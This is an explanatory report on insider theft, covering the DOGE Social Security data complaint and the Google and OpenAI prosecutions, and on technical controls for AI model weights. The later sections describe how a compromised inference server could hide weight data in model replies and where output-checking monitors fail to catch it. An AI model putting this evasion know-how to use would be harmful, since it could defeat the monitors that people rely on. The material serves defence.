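Researchers have not measured how insiders behave when they expect a pardon. In a recent complaint, an anonymous whistleblower alleges that a former government engineer kept a copy of Social Security records, wanted to use them at a private company and told a colleague that he expected a presidential pardon if he had broken the law. The engineer denies all wrongdoing. Two prosecutions of AI company employees, neither with any known prospect of clemency, show more clearly how much punishment a pardon would remove.

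### The Social Security complaint

The engineer worked at the Social Security Administration (SSA) in 2025 as part of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting project that Trump created and entrusted to Elon Musk. Starting in February, about a dozen DOGE staff moved into the agency's headquarters to look for fraud. The engineer had approved access to Social Security data while he worked there. In October he started a job with a government contractor.

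The whistleblower complained to the agency's inspector general on January 9, 2026, and amended the complaint on January 26. Kornfield, Dwoskin and Rein (2026) read the complaint and spoke to the whistleblower for *Whistleblower claims ex-DOGE member says he took Social Security data*. The engineer allegedly told several co-workers at the contractor that he had two restricted databases, at least one of them on a thumb drive. One was the Numident, the agency's master file of people with Social Security numbers, with their dates and places of birth, citizenship, race and parents' names. The other was the death file, which lists people who have died. Losing the Numident would be much worse, because approved users such as insurers can already buy a version of the death file.

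Together the databases cover more than 500 million people, living and dead. If each record took up 200 bytes, the two databases would total about 100 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary thumb drive.

According to the complaint, the engineer asked the whistleblower to help him move data from the drive to his own computer. He wanted to "sanitize" it there by removing personal details, then load it into the contractor's systems. A second colleague refused to help with the upload because of legal concerns. The engineer allegedly told this colleague that he expected a presidential pardon if his actions turned out to be illegal. The whistleblower does not allege that the engineer uploaded anything.

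### The denials and the inspector general's review

A lawyer for the engineer denied all the allegations. The SSA and the contractor told the Washington Post in January that they had not heard of the complaint. Both then looked into it, the contractor for two days, and said they had found no evidence to support it. The engineer had allegedly boasted of keeping his agency computer and "God-level" access to its systems, but an SSA official said that he lost his access and returned his laptop when he left.

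The official's statement is the most useful of the denials, because investigators can check it against the agency's equipment and account records. If it is right, either the engineer exaggerated to his colleagues or the complaint is wrong about what he told them. Someone who exaggerated about his access might have exaggerated about the thumb drive too. The contractor's search is weaker evidence, because a drive that nobody had plugged into a company computer would leave no trace on the company's systems.

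In a March 6 letter to the leaders of several congressional committees, the acting inspector general confirmed a review of an anonymous complaint about "the potential misuse of SSA data by a former DOGE employee". Fowler, Joffe-Block and Bond (2026) obtained the letter for NPR and reported on it in *The government is investigating new claims that DOGE misused Social Security data*. The acting inspector general gave no further details, on the ground that they could jeopardise an investigation and discourage others from coming forward. Publicly, the inspector general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. An SSA spokesperson told NPR that the agency, the engineer and the company had all "strongly refuted" the allegations.

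The letter therefore shows that the complaint exists and that the inspector general took it seriously enough to review. Neither the letter nor the Post's article, which was filed as an exhibit in a federal lawsuit in April, is evidence that the engineer took anything. Establishing whether the engineer did would probably require the agency's copying logs, a search of the engineer's own devices and sworn accounts from the co-workers. An inspector general can gather much of this but must leave any prosecution to the Justice Department, which answers to the president who could grant the pardon.

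### What the alleged remark would show

This complaint matters here because of the remark about a pardon, which is also one of the harder parts to verify. The engineer allegedly asked the whistleblower directly for help with the drive but made the remark to a different colleague, so the whistleblower may know of it only second-hand. That colleague's account would be much better evidence than the complaint.

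Even if the colleague confirmed the remark, the engineer might have meant it sincerely or might have been trying to reassure someone whose help he needed. He might also have taken the data long before he thought about a pardon. To show that political protection caused the act, an investigator would need some sign that he would have held back without it, such as messages about the risk written before he copied anything. A remark afterwards would show at most that he was not very worried.

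The complaint also suggests that the engineer may have thought he was still allowed to use the data. The whistleblower alleges that the engineer claimed to have permission for unrestricted access to Americans' Social Security data. In the summer of 2025 the Supreme Court had let DOGE members use the agency's data, though its ruling did not extend to outside contractors. If he believed he still had permission, fear of prosecution would have done little to restrain him, even if presidents had no power to pardon. Clear written rules and the prompt return of data would address that kind of mistake better than a higher expected penalty.

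Any confidence in a pardon would also have had a weak legal basis, because a president could pardon someone for a copy already made but not for an upload that had yet to happen. Leland Dudek, who ran the SSA when DOGE arrived, told the Post that sharing the Numident with unauthorised outsiders would be illegal, whether through the cloud or on a thumb drive. He said he did not know the details of the complaint.

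The colleague's alleged refusal fits the earlier prediction that someone without political protection will be reluctant to help a person who has it. But an employee of a government contractor who has "legal concerns" might be worried about being dismissed or sued, or about the company losing its contracts, rather than about prison. A pardon for the engineer would not remove those risks, which could be enough to deter an accomplice even if prosecutors do nothing.

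Whether or not the allegation is true, it came to light because someone at the contractor reported a conversation. The whistleblower stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, which is understandable but makes the account harder for others to check.

### What the government has admitted about the same records

The complaint followed earlier disclosures about DOGE's use of Social Security data. In August 2025, Charles Borges, then the SSA's chief data officer, filed a complaint alleging that DOGE staff had copied the records of more than 300 million Americans into a virtual database without following the agency's security procedures. Borges cited a June 2025 email thread in which officials discussed a DOGE request to copy the Numident. One official found the request unusual and wanted the agency's top IT official to approve it first. The top IT official, who was aligned with DOGE, approved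 it.

The SSA denied his allegations and said the data was in a secure environment cut off from the internet. But in January 2026 the Justice Department acknowledged in court papers that DOGE staff had accessed and shared sensitive Social Security data without the knowledge of agency officials. Fowler and colleagues report that the staff got around the agency's IT rules, shared data on outside servers, sent private records to DOGE colleagues elsewhere, and kept access to some data after a judge had temporarily blocked it. One staff member signed an agreement to share data with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in several states. The agency could not establish the full extent of what had happened.

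These admissions are stronger evidence than either whistleblower's account, because the government made them against its own interest. They also make the agency's later denials less reassuring, since officials had already failed to notice improper sharing of the same kind of data. But they concern separate breaches and do not confirm that the former engineer kept a copy of anything.

They also do not show that prosecutors were protecting anyone. According to the filing, officials had referred two DOGE employees to a federal watchdog for possible violations of the Hatch Act, which restricts political activity by government employees. The usual penalties are dismissal and other workplace discipline, and a violation does not by itself lead to prison, so a pardon would make very little difference to someone facing only that charge.

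The Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers, told Borges's lawyers that it would stop reviewing his allegations while the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, examined DOGE's access to data across the government. A GAO audit does not give whistleblowers the same protection, and legal experts told the Post that others might now be less willing to come forward. Borges said there "could be one or a million copies" of the data, and he feared that nobody would ever find out what had happened to it.

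### What GAO could not establish

GAO published part of that work, *DOGE* (2026), on September 29, 2026, after an 18-month audit. It covers six agencies, not including the SSA. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Department of Education, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission reported that their DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, some of them containing personal information. But the four agencies did not supply all the records GAO needed to confirm this, so it could not determine how much access the teams had or at what level. The other two, the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs, did not respond when GAO asked which systems their DOGE staff could use.

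GAO did not find that anyone at these agencies had stolen data, but it found the available records too incomplete to rule out theft. An agency with poor records can weaken deterrence without any action by the president, because an insider faces little risk of punishment if nobody can reconstruct what that person opened. In the earlier formula, poor records lower both the chance of discovery and the chance of conviction, even for insiders with no political connections.

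Good records can also clear people. In April 2026, GAO reported that a DOGE team had asked for access to personnel systems at the National Labor Relations Board, but found no evidence that the team's members had used any of them between mid-April and late July 2025. In a separate audit report that month on the Treasury's payment systems, GAO found incomplete security controls and one instance of a DOGE team member failing to secure information properly.

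DOGE's temporary organisation ended on July 4, before GAO reported in September. By then, its staff could have moved elsewhere in government or, like the engineer, to private employers. An 18-month audit may help prosecutors within the five-year limitation period, but it comes too late to stop anyone from leaving with a copy of the data.

### How Google discovered Linwei Ding's copying

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, is much better documented. Ding joined the company in 2019, worked on software for its AI data centres, and had legitimate access to confidential information about them. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes how prosecutors believe he took that information and how Google found out.

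| Date | Event, according to the indictment |
|---|---|
| May 21, 2022 | Ding begins uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account |
| June 2022 | A Chinese start-up offers him a job as chief technology officer |
| May 2, 2023 | The main series of uploads ends, after more than 1,000 files |
| By May 30, 2023 | He has founded his own company in China |
| December 2, 2023 | He uploads more files while in China, and Google notices |
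| December 8, 2023 | He signs a statement that he has deleted all his copies |
| December 14, 2023 | He books a one-way ticket to Beijing for January 7 |
| December 26, 2023 | He resigns |
| December 29, 2023 | Google learns of his company, suspends his access and finds the earlier uploads |
| January 6, 2024 | The FBI searches his home |

Google had many of the controls that security plans recommend. It limited the most sensitive information to employees who needed it, and it logged file transfers. Automated tools and human analysts looked for suspicious logins, such as one from a foreign address on a day when the employee's badge had opened a door in California. Ding got around the transfer monitoring by pasting material into the Notes app on his company laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those.

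Google discovered the main theft more than 19 months after Ding's first upload. Its logs had recorded his activity all along, since Google found the uploads once it searched his history. On December 8, a Google investigator already knew that Ding had sent files to a personal account. Ding said that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave, and he signed the deletion statement. Google found the other thousand files three weeks later, after it learned that he had pitched his company to investors in Beijing. If Google had searched his full history when it first caught him, it would probably have found those files then.

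The usual 60-day review of a departing employee's activity would have caught only part of this. It would have covered the December upload, because Ding's last day was due to be January 5, 2024. But the main series of uploads had ended eight months before that date, and Moore and colleagues found little benefit in reviewing more than 130 days. A company that finds one suspicious transfer should therefore search well beyond the standard period.

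On three days in December, security cameras also recorded a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this so that he would appear to be at work. Nothing suggests that the colleague knew about the files. A seemingly harmless favour can defeat a control, which is a reason to make sure that people asked to approve access to model weights understand what they are approving.

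The FBI's investigation located the files as well as providing evidence for a prosecution. Google's staff collected his company laptop and phone on January 4, but the company could not search his private accounts and devices. Agents searched his home the day before his flight and later obtained a warrant for the two cloud accounts, where they found the files. If officials had refused to investigate, Google might have been left to sue a man in Beijing. An insider with that kind of political protection would avoid the search as well as the sentence, and the owner's chance of recovering the material often depends on the search.

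### Ding's motive and the espionage charges

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official describes the verdict as the first on AI-related economic espionage charges. The stolen secrets concerned Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer, not model weights.

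On August 20, less than seven months after Ding's espionage convictions, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him on those counts but upheld his theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. None of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to have ties to that government. Chhabria wrote that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

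This fits a man pursuing money and advancement. The start-up offered him about $14,800 a month, or less than $180,000 a year, before a bonus and shares. That is not much for a Google engineer, so the shares and the title may have attracted him. He began copying before the earliest job email in the indictment, which suggests that he was not simply responding to an offer. Prosecutors argued at trial that he later uploaded more documents when potential investors asked for technical details, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*.

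The acquittal also shows how hard the heavier offence is to prove against an employee with commercial ambitions. Ding had applied to a government talent programme and written that his product would help China match international computing power. The jury found this evidence sufficient, but the judge disagreed. Prosecutors who charge an engineer with copying a model's weights for a foreign start-up could face the same difficulty and may have to settle for the ordinary theft offence, which carries a shorter maximum sentence.

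Ding clearly feared being found out. He disguised the uploads, arranged the false badge scans and lied to an investigator. He appears to have moved the secrets to his own computer after signing the statement that he no longer had them, since the Department of Justice dates that download to less than two weeks before he resigned. Fear of discovery changed how he stole but did not stop him. It is impossible to tell whether he feared prison or only losing his job. An insider who feared neither might have been much less careful, and so easier to catch.

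### A sentence of just under a year

On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay almost $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a $2,500 fine, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. A sentence just under a year can matter to a noncitizen like Ding because immigration law treats some theft convictions as aggravated felonies only if the sentence is a year or more.

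The maximum terms for his 14 original counts totaled 175 years, and those for the seven that remained totaled 70. Judges almost never add up maximum terms this way, so an engineer who looked only at the statutes would greatly overestimate the likely punishment.

Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution. They argued in their sentencing memorandum, summarised in MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), that Google had suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors could not show that he intended to cause financial harm. Federal sentencing guidelines tie the recommended term for theft largely to the size of the loss. This favours people who copy secrets, because the owner still has the original. But the guidelines also let a court consider what a secret cost to develop, which would be enormous for the weights of a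 leading model. Someone who stole weights might therefore face a much longer recommended sentence than Ding did, even if nobody had used the copy.

The judge also seems to have considered Ding an inept thief. In his August ruling, quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, he described the theft shown by the trial evidence as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". A more capable thief who had sold the material could hardly count on the same treatment.

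Chenguang Gong, an engineer at a Southern California company, received 46 months in prison and a $100,000 fine for stealing technology used to detect missile launches, according to the Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. Prosecutors sought 27 months for Levandowski before he was pardoned, citing the need for deterrence (*United States’ Sentencing Memorandum*, 2020). These cases suggest that an engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets can expect a few years in prison at most, unless the loss is very large or a foreign government is involved.

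Becker's formula gives a rough estimate of how this affects deterrence. Suppose an engineer considers a year in prison as bad as losing $1 million, and would also pay $200,000 in restitution and fines. With the 30% chance of conviction used earlier, the expected penalty is $360,000, compared with $3 million in the earlier example. A theft worth $2 million would then be profitable even with no hope of a pardon, unless discovery also led to large losses from dismissal, damaged reputation and civil damages. If the chance of discovery is 40%, those losses would have to be equivalent to at least $4.1 million to offset the gain.

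A pardon could reduce that engineer's expected loss by at most $360,000. Where courts already punish theft lightly, political protection therefore changes less than the statutory penalties suggest. This is little comfort to an AI company, because it also means that the threat of prosecution was a weak safeguard to begin with. The calculation does not apply to stealing weights for a hostile state, for which a judge might impose ten years or more. It also leaves out the distress and expense of being prosecuted, which Ding endured for two and a half years before he was sentenced.

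Ding's sentence was short, and it came more than four years after his first upload. He was free in the months after the verdict because Chhabria had decided that he was not a flight risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. By the time he was sentenced, the leading AI models of 2022 were long out of date. If he had stolen the weights of one, they would already have lost most of their commercial value.

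### Sanctions and the appeal

MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that Ding is appealing his conviction and also covered a further penalty in October. State Department sanctions on his business network covered five Chinese entities, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

Sanctions usually freeze property in the United States and stop Americans from doing business with the target. They can reach companies abroad that American courts could not easily punish, and the government does not need a criminal conviction to impose them. They might make stolen secrets harder to profit from, especially for a start-up that needs American chips or investors, though a company that relies on neither would have less to lose.

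Sanctions are a poor safeguard against an insider with political protection, even though a pardon does not automatically lift them. Through control of the State Department, the president can decide whom it sanctions. An administration that wanted to spare an offender from prison would have little reason to punish the offender's business.

### The recorder at OpenAI

Prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in a conference room to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. He first appeared in court on October 13, 2026, and has since pleaded not guilty. The account below comes from the criminal complaint and the company's statement, both described in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), and no court has tested it.

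Staff found the device on September 30, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television. The room had no camera, but footage from elsewhere in the office showed the engineer near the room, which he had no authority to use, about six times that month. The company then installed a camera there and, according to the FBI, recorded him entering and checking behind the television. He had also used a workplace tool to look up buildings, meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars. Before his arrest, he allegedly left a bag in another room containing his wallet, identification and a second recorder.

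The FBI arrested him on October 9, nine days after the discovery. OpenAI said that it had used its own AI models to help work out what the device was and where it came from, and that he had planted it only a few days before it was found. That was very quick compared with the 19 months at Google. Luck may partly explain the difference, since people don't come across log entries by chance as they might a strange object behind a television. OpenAI may also have missed other devices.

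Controls on model weights would not have kept out a recording device. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warned in their work on algorithmic insights that conversations between researchers can be valuable on their own. Locked meeting rooms and regular searches for hidden devices protect those conversations more directly than egress limits do.

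Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications, an offence that carries up to five years in prison. They do not have to show that the recordings contained a trade secret or that he meant to help a foreign government, the issue that undid Ding's espionage convictions. The case may therefore be easier to prove than one about stolen files.

The complaint does not explain what he allegedly wanted to do with the recordings. His Saudi nationality is not evidence of a motive, and nobody has publicly produced evidence that he worked for a government or a competitor. It would be a guess to say that he acted for a rival employer or a foreign service, planned to found a start-up, or was curious.

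If the accusation is true, he planted the device within weeks of Ding's sentence, while prosecutors were actively pursuing thefts of AI secrets. The threat of punishment would then have failed to deter him, even though he had no apparent reason to expect political protection. There is no evidence that Ding's short sentence encouraged him, since nothing suggests he knew or thought about it. One case also cannot show how often the threat works, because an engineer who considers hiding a recorder and decides against it leaves nothing for the FBI to find.

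OpenAI dismissed the engineer without waiting for a verdict. Even if the FBI had declined the case, the company could have removed the device, added the camera and ended his access to the building. But it could not have searched his home for other recordings, and he would have been free to take any such recordings to another employer.

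## Controls on model weights that do not depend on fear

A company that cannot count on officials to recover stolen weights has to stop the weights from leaving. Several technical controls help, whether or not the insider fears prosecution. Most either slow a theft or prevent one person from carrying it out alone.

### Removing standing access

An employee with standing access can open the weights at any time, even when their work doesn't require it. A company can remove standing access by granting only temporary permission, as Anthropic does. Employees there must also log in with a physical security key and give a reason each time.

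Temporary permission gives a company much less access to watch. If 50 engineers each need the weights for four hours a week, standing access gives them a combined 438,000 hours of possible access a year. Temporary permission cuts that to 10,400 hours, about 98% less, and any activity outside those hours is itself a warning sign.

An engineer could still misuse an approved session. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft of what a company would need to meet RAND's level 5, would prevent most such misuse by ending direct access for almost everyone. The weights would sit in isolated "Weight Enclaves" on a network with no outside connection, and nobody could write and run code interactively inside them. Engineers would submit programs, which could run on the weights only after being tested and signed. The draft aims to make such security possible by 2028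 or 2029, so nobody yet knows how well it would work in practice or how much it would slow research.

### Two-party authorisation and collusion

Two-party authorisation forces a lone insider to find an accomplice, and the evidence that Bunn and Sagan cite suggests that most insiders act alone. The rule is stronger when technology enforces it. One option in the draft standard is to divide a cryptographic key between two people, so that neither can unlock the weights alone. Software that merely records two approvals is easier to install, but its administrator may be able to change its settings.

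A second approver adds less protection when the two people's willingness to steal is correlated. Suppose 1% of staff would help with a theft. If approvers are independent, the chance that both people in a pair would help is 1 in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). But if political protection tends to cover people in the same circle, a willing person's approver might also be willing, say, 30% of the time. The chance that both would help then rises to 30 in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.3), even though the share of willing staff is still 1%.

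| People who must agree | Chance that all are willing |
|---|---|
| One person | 100 in 10,000 |
| Two independent people | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two people from the same protected circle | 30 in 10,000 |
| Three people from the same protected circle | 9 in 10,000 |
| Two people from the circle and one independent person | 0.3 in 10,000 |

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why the choice of approvers can matter more than how many there are. Adding a third person from the same circle reduces the risk less than replacing the second person with an outsider.

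Letting insiders pick their own approver also weakens the rule. If 20 colleagues can approve a request, and each independently has a 1% chance of being willing to collude, there is about an 18% chance that at least one of them is. The insider may already know which one. If software picks the approver at random, the chance falls to 1%. The US standards agency NIST, whose controls Thiergart and colleagues build on, suggests rotating approval duty to reduce collusion.

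A company can keep approvers independent by choosing people who do not answer to the same manager and did not get their jobs through the same patron. Otherwise, one executive could press both of them to agree. An approver from another employer, such as the cloud provider or an outside security firm, is even harder to pressure, because the AI company cannot dismiss or promote them. An approver working in London who approved a theft could also face charges under British law, which no US president can pardon. In a government agency, a career official would be a better check on a political appointee than another appointee.

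Companies should look at these ties rather than political opinions. Choosing approvers by how they vote would be illegal in some places and a poor guide, since most people who support a president have no hope of a pardon.

Approvers must be able to refuse requests without harming their careers. Anthropic requires employees to give a reason for a request, which helps approvers judge it against the employee's current work. Approvers who see dozens of routine requests a week may still stop reading them. Anthropic's 2025 account of its controls gives no refusal rate, so outsiders cannot tell how closely approvers read the requests.

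NIST also cautions that waiting for two people to approve an action can be dangerous when public safety requires an immediate response. A company can avoid much of this problem by requiring two people to grant access but only one to revoke it.

### Approved-software lists

Most computers run any program that their security software does not flag as a threat. With an approved-software list, a computer runs only the programs the company has listed. It can identify them by a digital signature or by a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

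Anthropic uses such lists on employees' devices and says they block less sophisticated malicious software. The lists are less effective against an insider, who may need only the programs already on the laptop. Linwei Ding, for example, copied Google's secrets using an ordinary notes app.

The lists matter more on the servers that hold the weights. Under the draft standard, a copying tool could run inside an enclave only if it had passed the company's tests and someone had signed it. The ability to sign tools is therefore as sensitive as access to the weights, and a company would be wise to require two people to approve each signature. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware does not stop someone from combining approved operations in a harmful way.

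The burden falls mainly on researchers, who constantly write new code. The draft standard therefore allows AI models to run experiments with less review on confined machines outside the enclaves, where the experiments have no direct access to the weights. Training a model or studying its internals requires direct access to the weights, so that work would have to follow the strict procedure.

### Hardware-held keys and confidential computing

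Encryption protects weights on a disk, but a computer has to decrypt them before it can run the model. An administrator with enough control over an ordinary machine could then read them from its memory. Confidential computing closes this gap by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware, which even the operating system cannot read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out how this can work:

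1. As the machine starts, its hardware measures the software it is about to run.
2. The hardware signs the measurement with a secret key of its own. This signed record, called an attestation, shows whether anyone has altered the software.
3. A key service checks the attestation and releases the decryption key only if the software is the approved version.
4. The protected hardware decrypts the weights, runs the model and encrypts the answer before sending it out.

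No employee needs to hold the decryption key for the model weights. An insider who copied the weight files from storage, or stole the disk, would have only encrypted data. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a company might keep the weights inside protected hardware from the start of training, so that even the company could not read them directly.

RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for its two highest security levels, provided the hardware resists physical attack, generates and stores the key itself, and runs only audited and signed software. Commercial products, including those from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, meet these conditions only in part. Amazon designed its system to keep out its own operators, and a third party has verified the design. This partly addresses the worry, raised in the dispute over Anthropic's policy, that a cloud company's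 staff could read the weights.

Protection is less complete on the specialised chips that run AI models. Thiergart and colleagues report that some of the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the machine's main processor, and that commercial products do not aim to withstand physical attacks. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) attributes this to manufacturers giving up physical resistance to keep the hardware fast. The gap matters more for insiders than for remote hackers, because some insiders work in the same room as the machines.

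The technology is also hard to use at scale. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked possible security projects with help from more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, and placed confidential computing fourth for importance. But the paper describes a "substantial" gap between demonstrations and working systems. Companies have to manage large numbers of keys, and they have to monitor machines and investigate incidents without seeing inside the machines. Most current work covers finished models rather than training. An insecure backup elsewhere could also defeat the protection.

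Gekker and colleagues propose a stronger device called a secure weight module. It would store the weights and run the model inside a sealed unit, with no operating system and no command for reading the weights out. The complete device is probably several years away. Leading firms estimate that resistance to tampering by the most capable states would alone take 18 months to four years to develop. Even a perfect module would not stop someone from training a rival model on the original model's answers.

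RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings designed solely to run finished models, with hardware links that carry data in only one direction. RAND says companies could build them today with proven technology if they accept fixed software, limited outside connections and restricted physical access. Because of these restrictions, RAND recommends the buildings for national security, emergency response and trial projects rather than for general use.

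### Egress limits

An egress limit takes advantage of the size of model weights, which are usually far larger than anything that needs to leave the network quickly. The trillion-parameter model from the earlier example takes up 1 terabyte. Transferring it out would take about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second, or about 116 days at 100 kilobytes a second.

| Outbound limit | Model weights (1 TB) | Two Social Security databases (about 100 GB) | Research document (10 MB) |
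|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB a second | 17 minutes | Under 2 minutes | Almost instant |
| 10 MB a second | 28 hours | 2.8 hours | 1 second |
| 100 KB a second | 116 days | 11.6 days | 100 seconds |

The last column shows why egress limits do so little for research secrets.

The delay helps only if someone notices the transfer and acts. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) gives a thief's chance of finishing undetected as (1 − p)^T, where p is the daily chance of detection and T is the transfer time in days. If p is 5%, a thief who needs 28 hours succeeds about 94% of the time, and one who needs 116 days about 0.3%. If nobody is watching, p is zero and both succeed, though the slower thief ends up with an older model. Brown and colleagues also found that thieves could shrink the weights by a factor of 16 or more, which would reduce 116 days to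 about a week, so the times in the table are upper limits.

Once someone notices a suspicious transfer, the company needs a person on duty who is allowed to cut the connection immediately, whoever the suspect is. Automatic cut-offs are faster, but they may interrupt service to customers when traffic rises for an innocent reason.

Thiergart and colleagues would build the cap into hardware, so it holds even when nobody detects the theft. A company can keep legitimate traffic under the cap by processing results inside the enclave, for example by removing a model's working notes before sending its answer. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives. That requirement could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, a problem the draft does not solve.

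A public chatbot cannot work with such a low limit. A service that sends out 1 TB of text a day averages almost 12 MB a second, enough to carry the example model out in a day. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to shrink the legitimate traffic. They asked a model for a shorter version of its answer and then compressed the text, which reduced it to about 3% of the original size. If a service that now needs 10 MB a second could do this for all its answers, it would need only 300 KB a second, and stealing the weights would take about 39 days instead of 28 hours. A small model on the receiving side would have to unpack the text.

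They also tried a method based on the game Twenty Questions. A small model drafts an answer and asks a larger model ten yes-or-no questions about it, so the larger model's replies take up only ten bits. On easier tests, the small model then solved 23% to 72% of the problems it had got wrong and a stronger model had got right. But much of this improvement came from giving the small model more time to think. On one set of school maths problems, it solved 23% of these problems with the larger model's help and 19% when it answered its own questions. Shorter answers therefore look like the more practical way to reduce traffic for now.

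Anthropic reported that to set its egress limits, it had to work out how data was leaving its systems, which also made suspicious transfers easier to detect and stop.

Network limits do not stop someone who can copy the weights to a drive and carry it out. The draft standard therefore requires at least two authorised people to be present in the secure areas at all times. Only the most thoroughly vetted staff may enter without an escort. Entry is through double doors that admit one person at a time. The standard also bans wireless devices. Keys held in hardware add protection, because a stolen drive is useless without the key.

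If the weights leak, a hidden mark in them can help identify the copy. Brown and colleagues found that such marks require few resources and are reasonably hard to remove. The marks could help a company prove in a lawsuit that a rival is using its model, though they cannot stop a theft.

### Checking a model's outputs

An insider who controls the servers that answer customers might hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking replies, which could stay within an egress limit. Output checking can reveal this by comparing the replies with those of a trusted copy of the model. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software uses a random number to choose one. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that the company can record. Given the same prompt and seed, the trusted copy should choose the same tokens, so a different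 token may be a sign of tampering.

Honest servers produce some mismatches too, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group their calculations. *DiFR* (2025), by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, introduced a way to test whether rounding could explain a mismatch. The method could detect almost perfectly, from 300 tokens, whether a provider had substituted a less precise version of a model.

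Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues applied the method to theft in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). Their design has a separate server check a random sample of replies and flag suspicious tokens for the security team. They proved a limit on how much anyone could send without raising suspicion, without trying to guess how a thief would behave. If the checker would accept only one token at a given point, that token can carry no hidden information. If it would accept two, the thief's choice between them can carry one bit, and if it would accept four, two bits. Adding these up gives the most that anyone could hide in a reply.

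The paper reports tests of the design on four openly available models, using 500 prompts from real conversations. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief could have used less than 0.5% of the information in the replies to smuggle out weights. The estimated time to steal a 1 TB model this way rises from about a day to more than 200 days. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as under 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. If the rate applies to each token, a 500-token reply would produce about five false flags at 1%, while only about one such reply in 20 would produce a flag at 0.01%.

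Checking replies takes much less computation than producing them. The checker can process a whole reply at once instead of one token at a time, which makes it roughly three to five times as efficient, and it needs only a small sample. Suppose a service sends 1 TB a day in messages of 2 KB, and a thief uses 1% of them. Checking one message in 5,000 would cover about 1,000 of the thief's messages every day. A company has another reason to pay for this checking, because it also finds software faults.

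The proof assumes that the thief cannot tamper with the checking server or its logs, or predict which replies it will check. It does not cover physical theft or indirect leaks, such as information in the timing of replies. The checking server does not have to answer customers quickly, so a company could keep it almost entirely disconnected from the main system.

A single odd token is weak evidence, so a company also needs a rule for adding up evidence. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) uses a score that starts at 1. The score can rise after a reply with an unusual mismatch and fall after a reply without one, and an alarm sounds if it reaches 200. If the traffic is honest, the chance that the score ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. The method allows another 1 in 200 for errors in measuring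 how often honest mismatches occur, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

Without such a rule, false alarms could make output checking unusable. Between 41% and 87% of honest replies contained at least one mismatch, depending on the model. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried raising an alarm whenever the 2025 method put a token in its most serious category. This flagged nearly every stream of honest traffic and missed the simpler of their two simulated attacks. The comparison is a little unfair to the 2025 paper, which left security teams to decide when to act.

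The new score detected the simpler attack, in which the thief does not know the seed, in all 1,000 simulated runs on each of four models. Detection typically took 6 to 14 replies, with no false alarms. A thief who knows the seed is harder to catch. On Qwen3-32B, the score detected every run that leaked about 0.026 bits per token, typically after 85 replies. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it detected none within 250 replies, even at 0.030 bits per token.

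At that rate and four bytes per token, a service sending 1 TB of text a day would need almost three years to leak a 1 TB model, even if the thief controlled every reply. By then the model would probably have lost most of its value. But a password or an encryption key is small enough to leak this way, which is another reason to keep keys in hardware that the server cannot read.

The 1% guarantee also holds only while the traffic resembles the honest sample the company used to set up the score. If customers start asking different kinds of questions, or engineers update the software, the company has to measure the honest mismatches again. Someone who could choose the sample or raise the alarm level could weaken the check without touching the weights. Two people should therefore have to approve changes to either, and at least one of them should have no role in running the servers.

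## Protecting sensitive data when the insider has authority over the safeguards

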